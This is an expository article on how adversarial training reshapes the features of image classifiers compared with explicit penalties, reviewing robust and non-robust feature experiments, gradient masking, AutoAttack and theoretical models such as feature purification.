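# What adversarial training changes in a deep network's features, compared with explicit penalties

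## Adversarial training, explicit penalties and the question between them

Adversarial training fits a classifier, most often a neural network that labels images, to inputs altered on purpose to make it err. Each training step finds the small change to each image that would most increase the network's error, then adjusts the network to label the changed image correctly. An explicit penalty has a related aim, but it leaves the training images unchanged and adds a term to the quantity that training minimises. This term grows when the network's weights are large or when its output reacts strongly to its input. Adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to small changes and also alters what they respond to in an image. Researchers disagree about whether a penalty can produce that second effect.

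The work goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for nearly identical images that it would label as something else. Changes too faint for a person to notice made AlexNet label several unrelated photographs "ostrich". They named such images adversarial examples, and found that other networks with different layouts or training data also misclassified many of them. Random noise reduces accuracy far less. Noise that made handwritten digits hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, while deliberately chosen changes about a sixteenth as large brought it to zero.

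Defining an adversarial example requires a way to measure the size of a change to an image. Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, that the network classifies correctly. An adversarial example is another valid image, within a distance ε (the perturbation radius) of x, that the network puts in a different class. Distance is usually measured in one of two norms: L∞, the largest change to any single pixel value, or L2, the straight-line length of the whole change. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the radii in standard use on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models: 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet, a much larger set of full-sized photographs. Radii in different norms are not directly comparable. Shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a change of L2 length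 1.7, far outside the L2 limit of 0.5, but that limit allows a single pixel value to change by half its range.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual form:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and δ for the change to the image. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. With ε = 0 the expression reduces to ordinary training.

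Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so practitioners approximate it. The fast gradient sign method computes the input gradient (the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel) and takes one step, moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and after each one pulls the image back inside the allowed radius. To test how much PGD misses, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case that gradient-based methods can find, though it cannot rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

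### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the inner problem can be solved exactly. The classifier computes the score w·x and predicts +1 or −1 from its sign. The correct label y is also +1 or −1, so the margin y w·x is positive when the prediction is right. The loss ℓ is a decreasing function of the margin, such as the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−margin)).

A change δ moves the margin by y w·δ. Since the loss rises as the margin falls, the worst δ is the one that makes y w·δ as negative as possible. Over all δ whose Lp norm is at most ε, the lowest value is −ε‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The quantity ‖w‖q is the dual norm of w: the largest value that w·u can take when u has length at most 1. L2 is its own dual, and the dual of L∞ is L1, the sum of absolute values. Hence

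max over ‖δ‖p ≤ ε of ℓ(y w·(x + δ)) = ℓ(y w·x − ε‖w‖q)

and the search over perturbations has disappeared. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived this for logistic regression under L∞, and Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, proved it for general norms and convex losses.

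For weights w = (3, −4), ε = 0.1 and a point with label +1, the worst change under L∞ is (−0.1, +0.1), because each coordinate moves against the sign of its weight. This lowers the margin by 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. Under L2, the worst change points directly opposite w, so it is (−0.06, +0.08) and lowers the margin by 0.1 × √(9 + 16) = 0.5.

Adversarial training of a linear model puts a norm penalty inside the loss, as Goodfellow and colleagues stressed, so the penalty's effect depends on the margin. If the point above has a margin of 1, the L∞ attack raises its logistic loss from 0.31 to 0.55. If it has a margin of 10, the same attack raises the loss by only about 0.00005, so the penalty nearly vanishes for confident, correct predictions. A term 0.1 × ‖w‖₁ added outside the loss would add 0.7 whatever the margin.

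Adversarial training and explicit penalties can still produce much the same model. In linear regression on a medical dataset, Ribeiro and colleagues found that L∞ adversarial training gave almost the same coefficients as the lasso, the standard method that adds an L1 penalty, and they give conditions under which the solutions coincide. The methods differ when there are more parameters than data points. Adversarial training with any radius below a certain threshold then yields exactly the smallest-norm model that fits the data perfectly, whereas the lasso and its L2 counterpart, ridge regression, approach such a model only as their penalty approaches zero.

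Adversarial training is exactly equivalent to adding a penalty for a different adversary. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) gave the adversary a single budget to divide among all the training points, instead of a separate ε for each. If no straight boundary separates the classes, some point is always on the wrong side. The adversary can use the entire budget on that point to full effect, so it always increases the total loss by the budget times the dual norm of w, which is a separate penalty term.

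Adversarial training can change how even a linear model weights its inputs, depending on the norm that bounds the attack. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) proved that, on data a linear classifier can separate with a margin, gradient descent under L∞ attack turns w towards the direction with the largest worst-case margin. This direction generally differs from the one that ordinary training finds. Under L2 attack the two directions are the same, because the attack reduces the margin of every unit-length w by the same ε.

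### The step to deep networks

A deep network has no single w, but close to a given image its loss behaves roughly like a linear function whose slope is the input gradient. The same argument then gives

max over ‖δ‖p ≤ ε of loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + ε‖∇x loss(x)‖q

The right-hand side is an ordinary loss plus a penalty on the size of the input gradient. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) showed that training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images is equivalent, to first order, to penalising the gradient norm with weight ε/2.

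This is only an approximation because the formula uses the slope of the loss at x, while the attack can move to any point within the radius, where the loss may climb more steeply or in another direction. If the loss is flat at a training image but rises sharply just beside it, the gradient penalty is zero and the adversarial loss is large. Early evidence is mixed on how much this matters at practical radii. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that first-order predictions matched their experiments closely. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed against the gradient, where the linear formula predicts a fall in the loss. They also found that perturbations aligned less with the gradient as the radius grew.

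Adversarial training can also be written exactly as a penalty in two-class problems where the classifier may be any function, unrestricted by an architecture. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (Bungert and Schmitt, 2026) starts from this known result. In this setting, adversarial training equals ordinary training plus ε times a term that measures how far the output can rise within the radius around examples of one class and how far it can fall around examples of the other. That term still contains the worst-case search. Adversarial training is therefore a penalty here if penalties are allowed to include the search, and the open question concerns penalties that avoid it.

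### Three families of penalty

Parameter-norm penalties act on the weights directly. The usual one, weight decay, adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss.

Spectral-norm penalties act on each layer as a whole. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is its largest singular value (*Parseval Networks*, 2017), which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The usual activation functions add no stretch, so in a plain stack of layers the product of the spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all possible inputs. This bound can grow exponentially with depth. For example, if each of ten layers stretches vectors by a factor of at most 2, the network could stretch them by a factor of up to 1,024.

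Input-gradient penalties add the norm of the input gradient at the training points to the loss, following the first-order formula above. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) likens the L2 version to ridge regression and the L1 version to a lasso applied locally around each input. Training with such a penalty requires differentiating a gradient, a technique Drucker and LeCun introduced in 1991 as double backpropagation.

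For a linear classifier, the three families of penalty are nearly equivalent. With w = (3, −4), the L2 norm of the weights, the spectral norm of the one-row matrix w and the length of the score's gradient, which is w itself, are all 5. In a deep network, the penalties can differ. If the weights of one layer are multiplied by 10 and those of the next are divided by 10, a network with the common ReLU activation (which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero) still computes the same function. Its input gradients and the product of its spectral norms are unchanged, but its weight-decay term may be many times larger. The other two penalties also differ in scope, since a bound on the Lipschitz constant covers every input, including images that look like static, while a gradient penalty covers only inputs near the training images. The linear result therefore doesn't show which penalty,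 if any, can substitute for adversarial training in a deep network.

### What changes, and how to measure it

A network's representation of an image is the set of activations that encode it, usually those of the last hidden layer. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) uses the representation in the most common way. It runs images from a new task through a trained network, keeps the last hidden layer's outputs as features, and fits a linear classifier on them. How well the classifier works is one test of whether the features have changed. Another is whether the network follows an object's shape or its surface texture when the two conflict. The most visible sign of a change is the input gradient, which looks like noise in an ordinary network but tends to trace the object and its edges in an adversarially trained one. Researchers call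 gradients that trace the object perceptually aligned.

Robustness is measured by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under attack at a stated norm and radius. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, compare two ImageNet networks of the same design. The ordinary one labels 85% of clean images correctly and none under attack at 4/255, while the adversarially trained one labels 77% of clean images correctly and 56% under the same attack. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model in Bunzel's survey reaches 93.6% on clean images and 75.3% under attack. A perfect score is probably out of reach at that radius. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate from a small trial that people's accuracy on attacked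 images also levels off near 90%, because some of these images no longer match their labels.

Any such figure depends on the attack used, since a weak attack makes a fragile network look strong. The best-known problem is gradient masking, in which a network resists an attack only because its gradients give the attack nothing useful to follow. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a network whose class scores were so large that the computed loss was flat for almost every pixel, so PGD failed. Dividing all the scores by a constant made PGD work without changing any of the network's decisions. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of nine defences from one leading conference relied on a form of gradient masking.

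Croce and Hein developed AutoAttack, which is now the standard test of adversarial robustness. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size, a third gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the network's outputs. The user has nothing to tune. In tests on more than 50 published models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than reported for nearly all of them, and by more than 10% for 13. Such testing matters especially for input-gradient penalties, because they reward small gradients, and a network can have small gradients at the training points without being robust around them.

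### Three positions

One view is that adversarial training selects different features. On this view, images contain robust features, which still predict the label under small worst-case changes to the image, and non-robust features, which do not, and adversarial training makes the network rely on the robust ones. A second view is that adversarial training is a local penalty on sensitivity, so a suitable explicit penalty should have the same effect. The most exact statement of this view is a theorem about operator norms. A third view is that the features change because the network is robust, however it became so.

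These views overlap, but some results would distinguish them. If a penalised network matched an adversarially trained one in robust accuracy but still had noisy gradients or poor transfer, the claim that the features follow from robustness would be wrong. If a network had small gradients at every training image but still lost most of its accuracy under AutoAttack, the first-order formula could not fully explain what adversarial training does. If penalties reproduced the readable gradients, the transfer and the preference for shape all at once, there would be little reason to think that training on attacked images has a special role in selecting features.

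## The case that adversarial training selects different features

The view that adversarial training selects features comes mainly from Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns any pattern that helps predict the label, including fragile (non-robust) ones that people cannot see. The group holds that many adversarial examples arise from these fragile patterns, which would mean that a vulnerable network has learned real patterns in its data.

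### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a simple data distribution in which this provably happens. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 coordinates:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise
- x₂ to x₍d+1₎ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1

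With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, the sign of x₁ gives the right label 95% of the time, and the sign of any one weak coordinate only 51.6% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak coordinates has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99.99% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy should therefore rely on the average.

An adversary who can change every coordinate by up to 0.08 has little effect on x₁, which is always +1 or −1, but can move the mean of every weak coordinate from 0.04y to −0.04y. The average of the weak coordinates then predicts the wrong class as reliably as it used to predict the right one. Each unit of weight on any coordinate lets the adversary reduce the margin by 0.08, but it adds only 0.04 to the expected margin on a weak coordinate, compared with 0.90 on x₁. A linear classifier that has to withstand the attack must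 therefore drop the weak coordinates, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

The trade-off also applies to non-linear classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) once the perturbation radius reaches 2η. Suppose clean accuracy is 99%. Since x₁ is wrong in 5% of cases and the classifier can be wrong in only 1%, it must predict against x₁ in at least four-fifths of the cases where x₁ is wrong. An attack can make an input with a correct x₁ look like an input from the other class with a wrong x₁, so the classifier predicts against x₁ just as often there, this time mistakenly. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 20% = 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. More data would not raise these limits, because they come from the data distribution.

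Linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens showed a similar effect in real images. Ordinary training gave weight to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave them none. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

These examples show why a robust classifier must ignore weak features, but not that adversarial training is the only way to make it do so. For a linear model, an L∞ attack introduces the term ε‖w‖₁ inside the loss, and an ordinary L1 penalty also drives the weights of weak features to zero.

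### What counts as a robust feature

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned the idea into definitions. A feature is any function f from images to real numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For two classes labelled +1 and −1:

- f is ρ-useful if the average of y f(x) is at least ρ, for some ρ > 0
- a useful f is γ-robustly useful if the average of [ min over allowed δ of y f(x + δ) ] is at least γ, for some γ > 0
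- f is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but does not keep a correlation of zero or more under attack

In the example above, an attack lowers the usefulness of x₁ from 0.90 to 0.82. It lowers the usefulness of the average of the weak coordinates, rescaled to variance 1, from 0.97 to −0.97. Ordinary training favours the average because it depends only on the values before the attack, whereas adversarial training depends on the values under attack and so favours x₁.

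For linear features the robust usefulness has a simple formula, which Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out. If f(x) is a·x divided by its standard deviation s, then

robust usefulness = average of y f(x) − ε‖a‖∗ / s

where ‖a‖∗ is the dual norm from the linear case. Whether a linear feature counts as robust therefore depends on whether its usefulness outweighs a norm penalty.

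Ilyas and colleagues reach a similar point in a case that they solve almost exactly. Two classes follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same covariance matrix Σ, and the classifier has to estimate both. Ordinary training recovers the true values. Adversarial training under L2 recovers the true mean but, for small radii, replaces Σ with

½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows with the radius. Suppose that the class means are equally far apart in two directions, whose variances are 1 and 0.01. The ordinary classifier gives the second direction 100 times the weight of the first, because it contains so little noise. With 1/λ = 0.1, the formula turns the variances into 1.19 and 0.14, and the ratio of the weights drops to about 9. Ridge regression has much the same effect, since it too adds a constant to every variance. Selecting features and penalising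 weights are hard to tell apart here, and any real difference has to show up in deep networks.

The definitions also have a weakness. Goh noted that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though the fragile part does not predict the label. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition vacuous because, for every robust feature, another function agrees with it on all real data but changes abruptly just beside the data. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features in the formal sense. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions are looser than the intuition behind them, so the case rests on their experiments.

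### Ordinary training on altered images

The most important experiment here changes the training images but not the training method. Ilyas and colleagues first trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, with an L2 radius of 0.5. For each training image x, they then picked another training image at random, regardless of its label, and adjusted its pixels until the network's last hidden layer gave nearly the same activations as for x. They gave this new image the label of x. It is meant to contain the features of x that the robust network uses, while everything else in it comes from an unrelated picture and so shouldn't help predict the label.

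They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the source. The table gives accuracy on clean test images and under L2 attack.

| Training | Clean | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
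| Ordinary, images matched to the adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images matched to an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The networks in the last two rows were trained with the same loss, learning rate and weight decay, and only the images differed. Robust accuracy at radius 0.25 was 48% for one and under 1% for the other. If ordinary training on altered data yields robustness, then the features in the data affect robustness, and it cannot come only from a smoothness term in the training objective. New networks with a different architecture from the source network gave the same results, so the images do not just encode the source network's weights.

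The robust images came from an adversarially trained network, so the experiment shows that a new network can gain robustness from that network's features, but not that only adversarial training can find such features. The obvious test would be to repeat the experiment with a source network trained with an explicit penalty. Training on these images may also have made the new network smoother, in which case smoothness would still be part of the mechanism. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) say that they don't attribute adversarial examples purely to the dataset.

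Later work also questioned the new network's robustness. Ilyas and colleagues had attacked it with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with a second loss function, and its accuracy levelled off at about 48%. However, both attacks follow gradients. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, found that networks trained on the robust images have vanishing input gradients, a form of gradient masking. Once the perturbations are large enough, these networks fail against attacks that don't depend on the gradients.

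Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, rebuilt the robust images and got a milder result. A network trained on them kept about 19% accuracy under AutoAttack at L2 radius 0.5, not far below the original 21.9%. At L∞ radius 4/255 they report 12%. They note that Tsilivis and colleagues trained without data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), which can make a large difference. Some robustness therefore seems to pass through the data, but at L2 radius 0.5 it is only about a quarter of what adversarial training achieves.

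### Learning from mislabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues designed their second experiment to show that non-robust features exist and are useful on their own. For each training image, they chose a wrong class, added a perturbation of L2 length at most 0.5 that made an ordinary network predict that class, and relabelled the image to match. The resulting dataset looks mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on it did well on the original, correctly labelled test set.

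In one version they chose the wrong class at random, and the new network reached 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. In the other they shifted every class by one, so all birds were labeled cats and all deer were labeled dogs. This test is harder because the visible features consistently predict the wrong label, but the new network still reached 43.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet classes into nine broad categories, accuracy was 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% with shifted ones.

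A control supports their reading. When they made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, the new network's accuracy on the shifted version fell to 5.8%. It had learned the visible features instead, and scored 65.5% on a test set with shifted labels. The main result also partly answers Goh's objection to the definitions. If the perturbations had changed only useless components of mixed features, the useful components would have stayed paired with the wrong labels, and the new network would have failed on the original test set.

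The random version is weaker evidence. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations also contain faint traces of robust features. To test this, he trained a linear classifier using only features he could prove were robust. After training on the randomly labelled images, the classifier reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so robust features may account for part of the 63.3%. After training on the shifted version, it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy on that version.

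*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) suggests instead that a new network could learn by copying a trained one, because the wrong labels match the trained network's predictions. To show that this is possible without any perturbations, Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong. A new network trained only on these images, with the first network's wrong labels, reached 49.7% test accuracy. In another experiment, he used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing. A new network trained only on the clothing and these labels, such as "8" for a dress, classified 91% of real digits correctly.

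The MIT group replied that copying features from one network to another is what they had in mind, and that it could not produce an accurate network unless the copied features were useful on real images. That seems right to me as far as the existence of useful features goes, but

Wallace's results show that a network can learn from wrong labels without any perturbation, so the accuracy figures alone don't prove that the perturbations supply the features.

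Nakkiran provides better evidence on that point, though he meant his experiment as a criticism. He built adversarial examples designed to fool one network and no others. His attack lowers the target network's loss on the wrong label while also lowering the loss of ten other networks on the right label. At L∞ radius 8/255, it fooled the target network 98.6% of the time. Only 0.8% of these examples fooled a freshly trained network in the same way, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. He then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. Training on PGD examples gave 23.7% accuracy on the correct labels, and training on his own gave 2.5%. His examples also matched the target network's predictions, so the new network should have learned from them too if copying those predictions were enough. The content of the perturbation therefore seems to matter.

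Nakkiran's figures also suggest that networks sometimes prefer robust features to non-robust ones. In his L∞ version with ordinary PGD, the new network scored higher on the shifted labels (40.4%) than on the correct ones (23.7%), so it relied more on what people can see. In the original L2 experiment, the preference was reversed, with 43.7% on the correct labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones.

Nakkiran's other example has no fragile features to select against. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands L∞ changes of up to 0.9. But when Nakkiran trained a deep network until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its prediction on nearly every test image. The network had been robust after a single pass through the data. To fit the wrong labels, it later had to change its output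 sharply between almost identical images, which raised its Lipschitz constant. An explicit penalty on sensitivity should prevent this kind of fault. The MIT group agreed that such "bugs" exist, and claimed only that fixing them would not remove the vulnerability that comes from useful features.

### Are non-robust features useful without labels?

In all of these experiments, networks learn to predict labels. Li and colleagues asked whether the same features help networks that learn without labels. They trained networks on robust and non-robust versions of the images using contrastive learning, which matches altered versions of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, which removes added noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to the resulting representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from ordinary images.

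On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the three methods and ordinary supervised training was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, non-robust features scored 0.65 with supervised training but only 0.14 with diffusion. Robust features scored 0.86 with diffusion. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with different designs, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

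That conclusion may be too strong. Training without labels is unlikely to preserve a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting labels, so a low score does not mean the pattern is useless for classification. But the results are evidence against treating robust and non-robust features as equally good descriptions of an image. They also support the idea that adversarial training changes the kind of feature a network learns, since the features it selects remain useful under very different training methods.

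### Looking inside the representation

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) examined these features directly in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, comparing an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on Restricted ImageNet with the same architecture and weight decay. The ordinary network classified 98.0% of clean images correctly, but only 4.7% under an L2 attack of radius 3. The adversarially trained network classified 92.4% of clean images correctly and 81.9% under the same attack.

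Their main test was to invert the representation. They started from one image and changed its pixels until its last-hidden-layer activations matched those of a second, unrelated image. With the ordinary network, the result still looked like the starting image, even though its activations almost matched those of the second. With the adversarially trained network, the result resembled the second image. This also worked when they started from random noise, and for objects from classes the network had not seen in training.

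Engstrom and colleagues also changed images to maximise a single activation, without adding rules about what natural images look like. Earlier researchers had used such rules to get clearer pictures from ordinary networks, which makes it hard to know whether a pattern comes from the network or from the rules. In the adversarially trained network, Engstrom and colleagues' method produced recognisable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs, and the same activation gave the same pattern from different starting images. In the ordinary network it mostly produced noise.

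One could object that the adversarially trained network merely changes its activations slowly, so matching them requires a large change to the image. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by limiting how far the pixels could move. The network's activations came close to the target only when the limit was much larger than the radius used in training, so they argue that the effect goes beyond local robustness. But a small Lipschitz constant would produce the same result, because it limits how fast the activations can change at any distance. A small constant doesn't obviously explain why the second image appears when the activations match. Engstrom and colleagues tested no network trained with an explicit sensitivity penalty, so their results don't show whether the second image would also appear with such a network.

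## Theories of how adversarial training reshapes features

The experiments with robust and non-robust images compare networks after training and don't explain why gradient descent learns different features when the training images are adversarially perturbed. Several theories derive this change in models small enough to track each weight. Each theory fully specifies its data and network, so one can also work out roughly what an explicit penalty would do in the same setting.

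### Removing dense mixtures

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, assume that every image is a sum of a few features drawn from a large stock:

x = Mz + ξ

The columns M₁ to M_d of the matrix M are the possible features, z lists how much of each feature the image contains, and ξ is random noise. Only about k of the d entries of z are nonzero, with k much smaller than d. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons starts from random weights and learns by gradient descent to predict the label.

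After ordinary training, a neuron that has learned feature j has weights of roughly this form:

w = (a constant) × Mⱼ + the sum over all other features of (about k/d) × Mⱼ′

The first term is the feature the neuron needs. Allen-Zhu and Li call the second a dense mixture because it contains a trace of every other feature. Every feature is slightly correlated with the label, so gradient descent keeps adding a little of each one to the mixture.

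Natural images barely activate the mixture because they contain few features, whose contributions largely cancel. An attacker can add a tiny amount of every feature at once, choosing the signs so that the contributions add up. Relative to its length, such a change moves the mixture's response about √d times as much as a natural image does, according to bounds restated in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (Zhou and Pei, 2025).

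In a simplified example, there are a million features, and each image contains 400 of them, each with a value of +0.05 or −0.05. The label is the sign of their sum. Every image therefore has L2 length 1, and the sum is typically about 1 in size. The network has two neurons for each feature, one that activates when the feature's value is above 0.025 and one that activates when it is below −0.025. If each neuron responds only to its own feature, an attacker needs a change of L2 length 0.025 to reverse a typical prediction. If each neuron's input also includes every other feature with a weight of 0.0004, a change of length about 0.004 is enough.

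Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training removes most of the mixture and leaves the main feature in place. The resulting network withstands every perturbation within the radius, even though the training attack takes only one step along the input gradient. In their account, ordinary training already finds the right features, and adversarial training purifies them. Another account holds that adversarial training instead selects robust features and discards fragile ones.

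They also prove that some simpler models cannot withstand perturbations of this radius, however one trains them: linear classifiers, low-degree polynomials and the network's neural tangent kernel, which approximates the network as linear in its weights near their starting values. A linear classifier has no thresholds, so it adds up the small changes to all million features in the example, and a perturbation of length 0.001 is enough to reverse its prediction. No penalty could make these models robust at this radius, so we can infer little about this task from the near-equivalence of penalties and attacks in linear models.

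Allen-Zhu and Li prove that clean training, as they define it, doesn't make the network robust, even though it includes two parameter-norm penalties, weight decay and a penalty on the cube of each neuron's weight length. The example suggests that these penalties fail because the mixture adds only 16% to a neuron's squared length, so removing it barely reduces the penalties. Weight decay also shrinks the useful feature in the same proportion as the mixture. The theorem covers only the penalty strength they chose, so it doesn't rule out that another strength could work.

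Penalties on sensitivity should do much better. In the example, the mixture lengthens the input gradient of the network's score from 20 to about 160 and, counting one neuron per feature, raises the spectral norm of the weight matrix from 1 to about 400. Changes shorter than about 0.02 don't switch any neuron on or off, so within that range the score is exactly linear around each image, and the worst-case loss depends only on the score and the length of its gradient. Adversarial training with such small changes therefore amounts to a gradient penalty inside the loss. This calculation compares finished networks, so it doesn't prove that gradient descent with such a penalty would find the clean one, but the theory gives no reason to think that only adversarial training could.

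### Few strong features and many weak ones

Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, model a network that has to choose between two kinds of feature. An image consists of patches, and each class has one robust feature u and one non-robust feature v. Every patch contains either αu or βv plus random noise, where α and β are the strengths of the features. The theory rests on these assumptions:

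- the robust feature is much stronger in its patches (α is much larger than β), while β is comparable to the length of the noise
- the non-robust feature fills many more patches, so that the sum of β^τ over its patches far exceeds the sum of α^τ over the robust ones, for some power τ of at least 3
- the L∞ radius of the attack is comparable to β, so an attacker can erase v from a patch but not u

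A cat's ears would be a robust feature, visible in a few patches, while its fur texture would be a non-robust feature, spread over many patches.

The network compares each patch with a set of learned filters. Its activation function grows cubically for small inputs and linearly for larger ones. Li and Li show that two networks can fit the data almost perfectly, one with filters made only of robust features and the other with filters made only of non-robust features. Only the first withstands attack. The features the network learns therefore depend on how it is trained as well as on the data.

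The main theorem describes the network that each training method produces, with high probability, when the patches have enough dimensions. Ordinary training produces a network that classifies almost all clean images correctly, even with the robust features blanked out, but misclassifies almost every image when an attack replaces the non-robust features with those of another class. Adversarial training produces a network that classifies correctly from the robust features alone and withstands almost every attack within the radius.

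Early in training, a filter's weight on a feature grows in proportion to the square of its current size, multiplied by the sum of the feature's cubed strengths across the patches. In Li and Li's simulation, each image has one robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen non-robust patches of strength 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. The weight on the non-robust feature therefore grows faster, and the gap widens because larger weights grow faster. Once the non-robust feature fits the training images, the loss is close to zero and the weight on the robust feature barely grows.

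Adversarial training starts the same way, with the network learning the non-robust feature first. The theory uses an attack that moves the image in proportion to the gradient, up to a limit, so the attack is weak until the network has learned something. Once the network has learned the non-robust feature, the attack becomes strong enough to cancel it, and that feature stops growing. The simulation uses an attack radius of 1.2, which exceeds the non-robust feature's strength of 1 but leaves the robust patch with a strength of 0.8. The robust feature therefore keeps growing and overtakes the non-robust one. In the simulation this happened after about 150 of 1,000 passes through the data, and robust accuracy stayed at zero until then.

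Li and Li found a similar pattern in deeper networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. They tested the networks on robust and non-robust versions of the images, made using a method similar to that of Ilyas and colleagues. Ordinary training mostly raised accuracy on the non-robust versions, while adversarial training limited that increase and raised accuracy on the robust ones.

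The paper compares only ordinary and adversarial training, but its simulation settings allow a rough calculation for penalties. Suppose the network must give the correct class a score of 1, and that the activation is linear where a feature is present and flat elsewhere. The robust feature appears once with strength 2, so its filter needs a weight of 1/2. The non-robust feature appears fifteen times with strength 1, so its filter needs a weight of only 1/15. Weight decay would therefore favour the non-robust feature, the opposite of what adversarial training does.

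Which feature an input-gradient penalty favours depends on the norm it uses. The robust filter has a gradient of 1/2 in a single coordinate, and the non-robust filter has a gradient of 1/15 in each of fifteen coordinates. In L1, the dual of the norm that bounds the attack, these gradients have sizes 0.5 and 1, so the penalty favours the robust feature. In L2, the sizes are 0.5 and 0.26, so it favours the non-robust feature.

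Even the L1 penalty might not lead to the same network. Adversarial training makes the non-robust solution fail on the training images, so the loss stays high until the network learns something else. With a penalty, the non-robust solution still fits the clean images, and the penalty only adds to its loss. If the penalty is weak, a network that learns this solution first may keep it. The calculation can't show whether gradient descent would move away from it, because that depends on the training dynamics.

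### Features that adversarial training fails to learn

Later work uses these models to explain what adversarial training leaves out. Zhou and Pei combine dense mixtures with data in which every class has two useful features. Most images show both, and the rest show only one. A network learns one feature first. Learning the second would let it recognise the images that show only that feature, but the new weights initially contain a large dense mixture. An attacker can exploit this mixture to attack images with both features, which the network could already classify.

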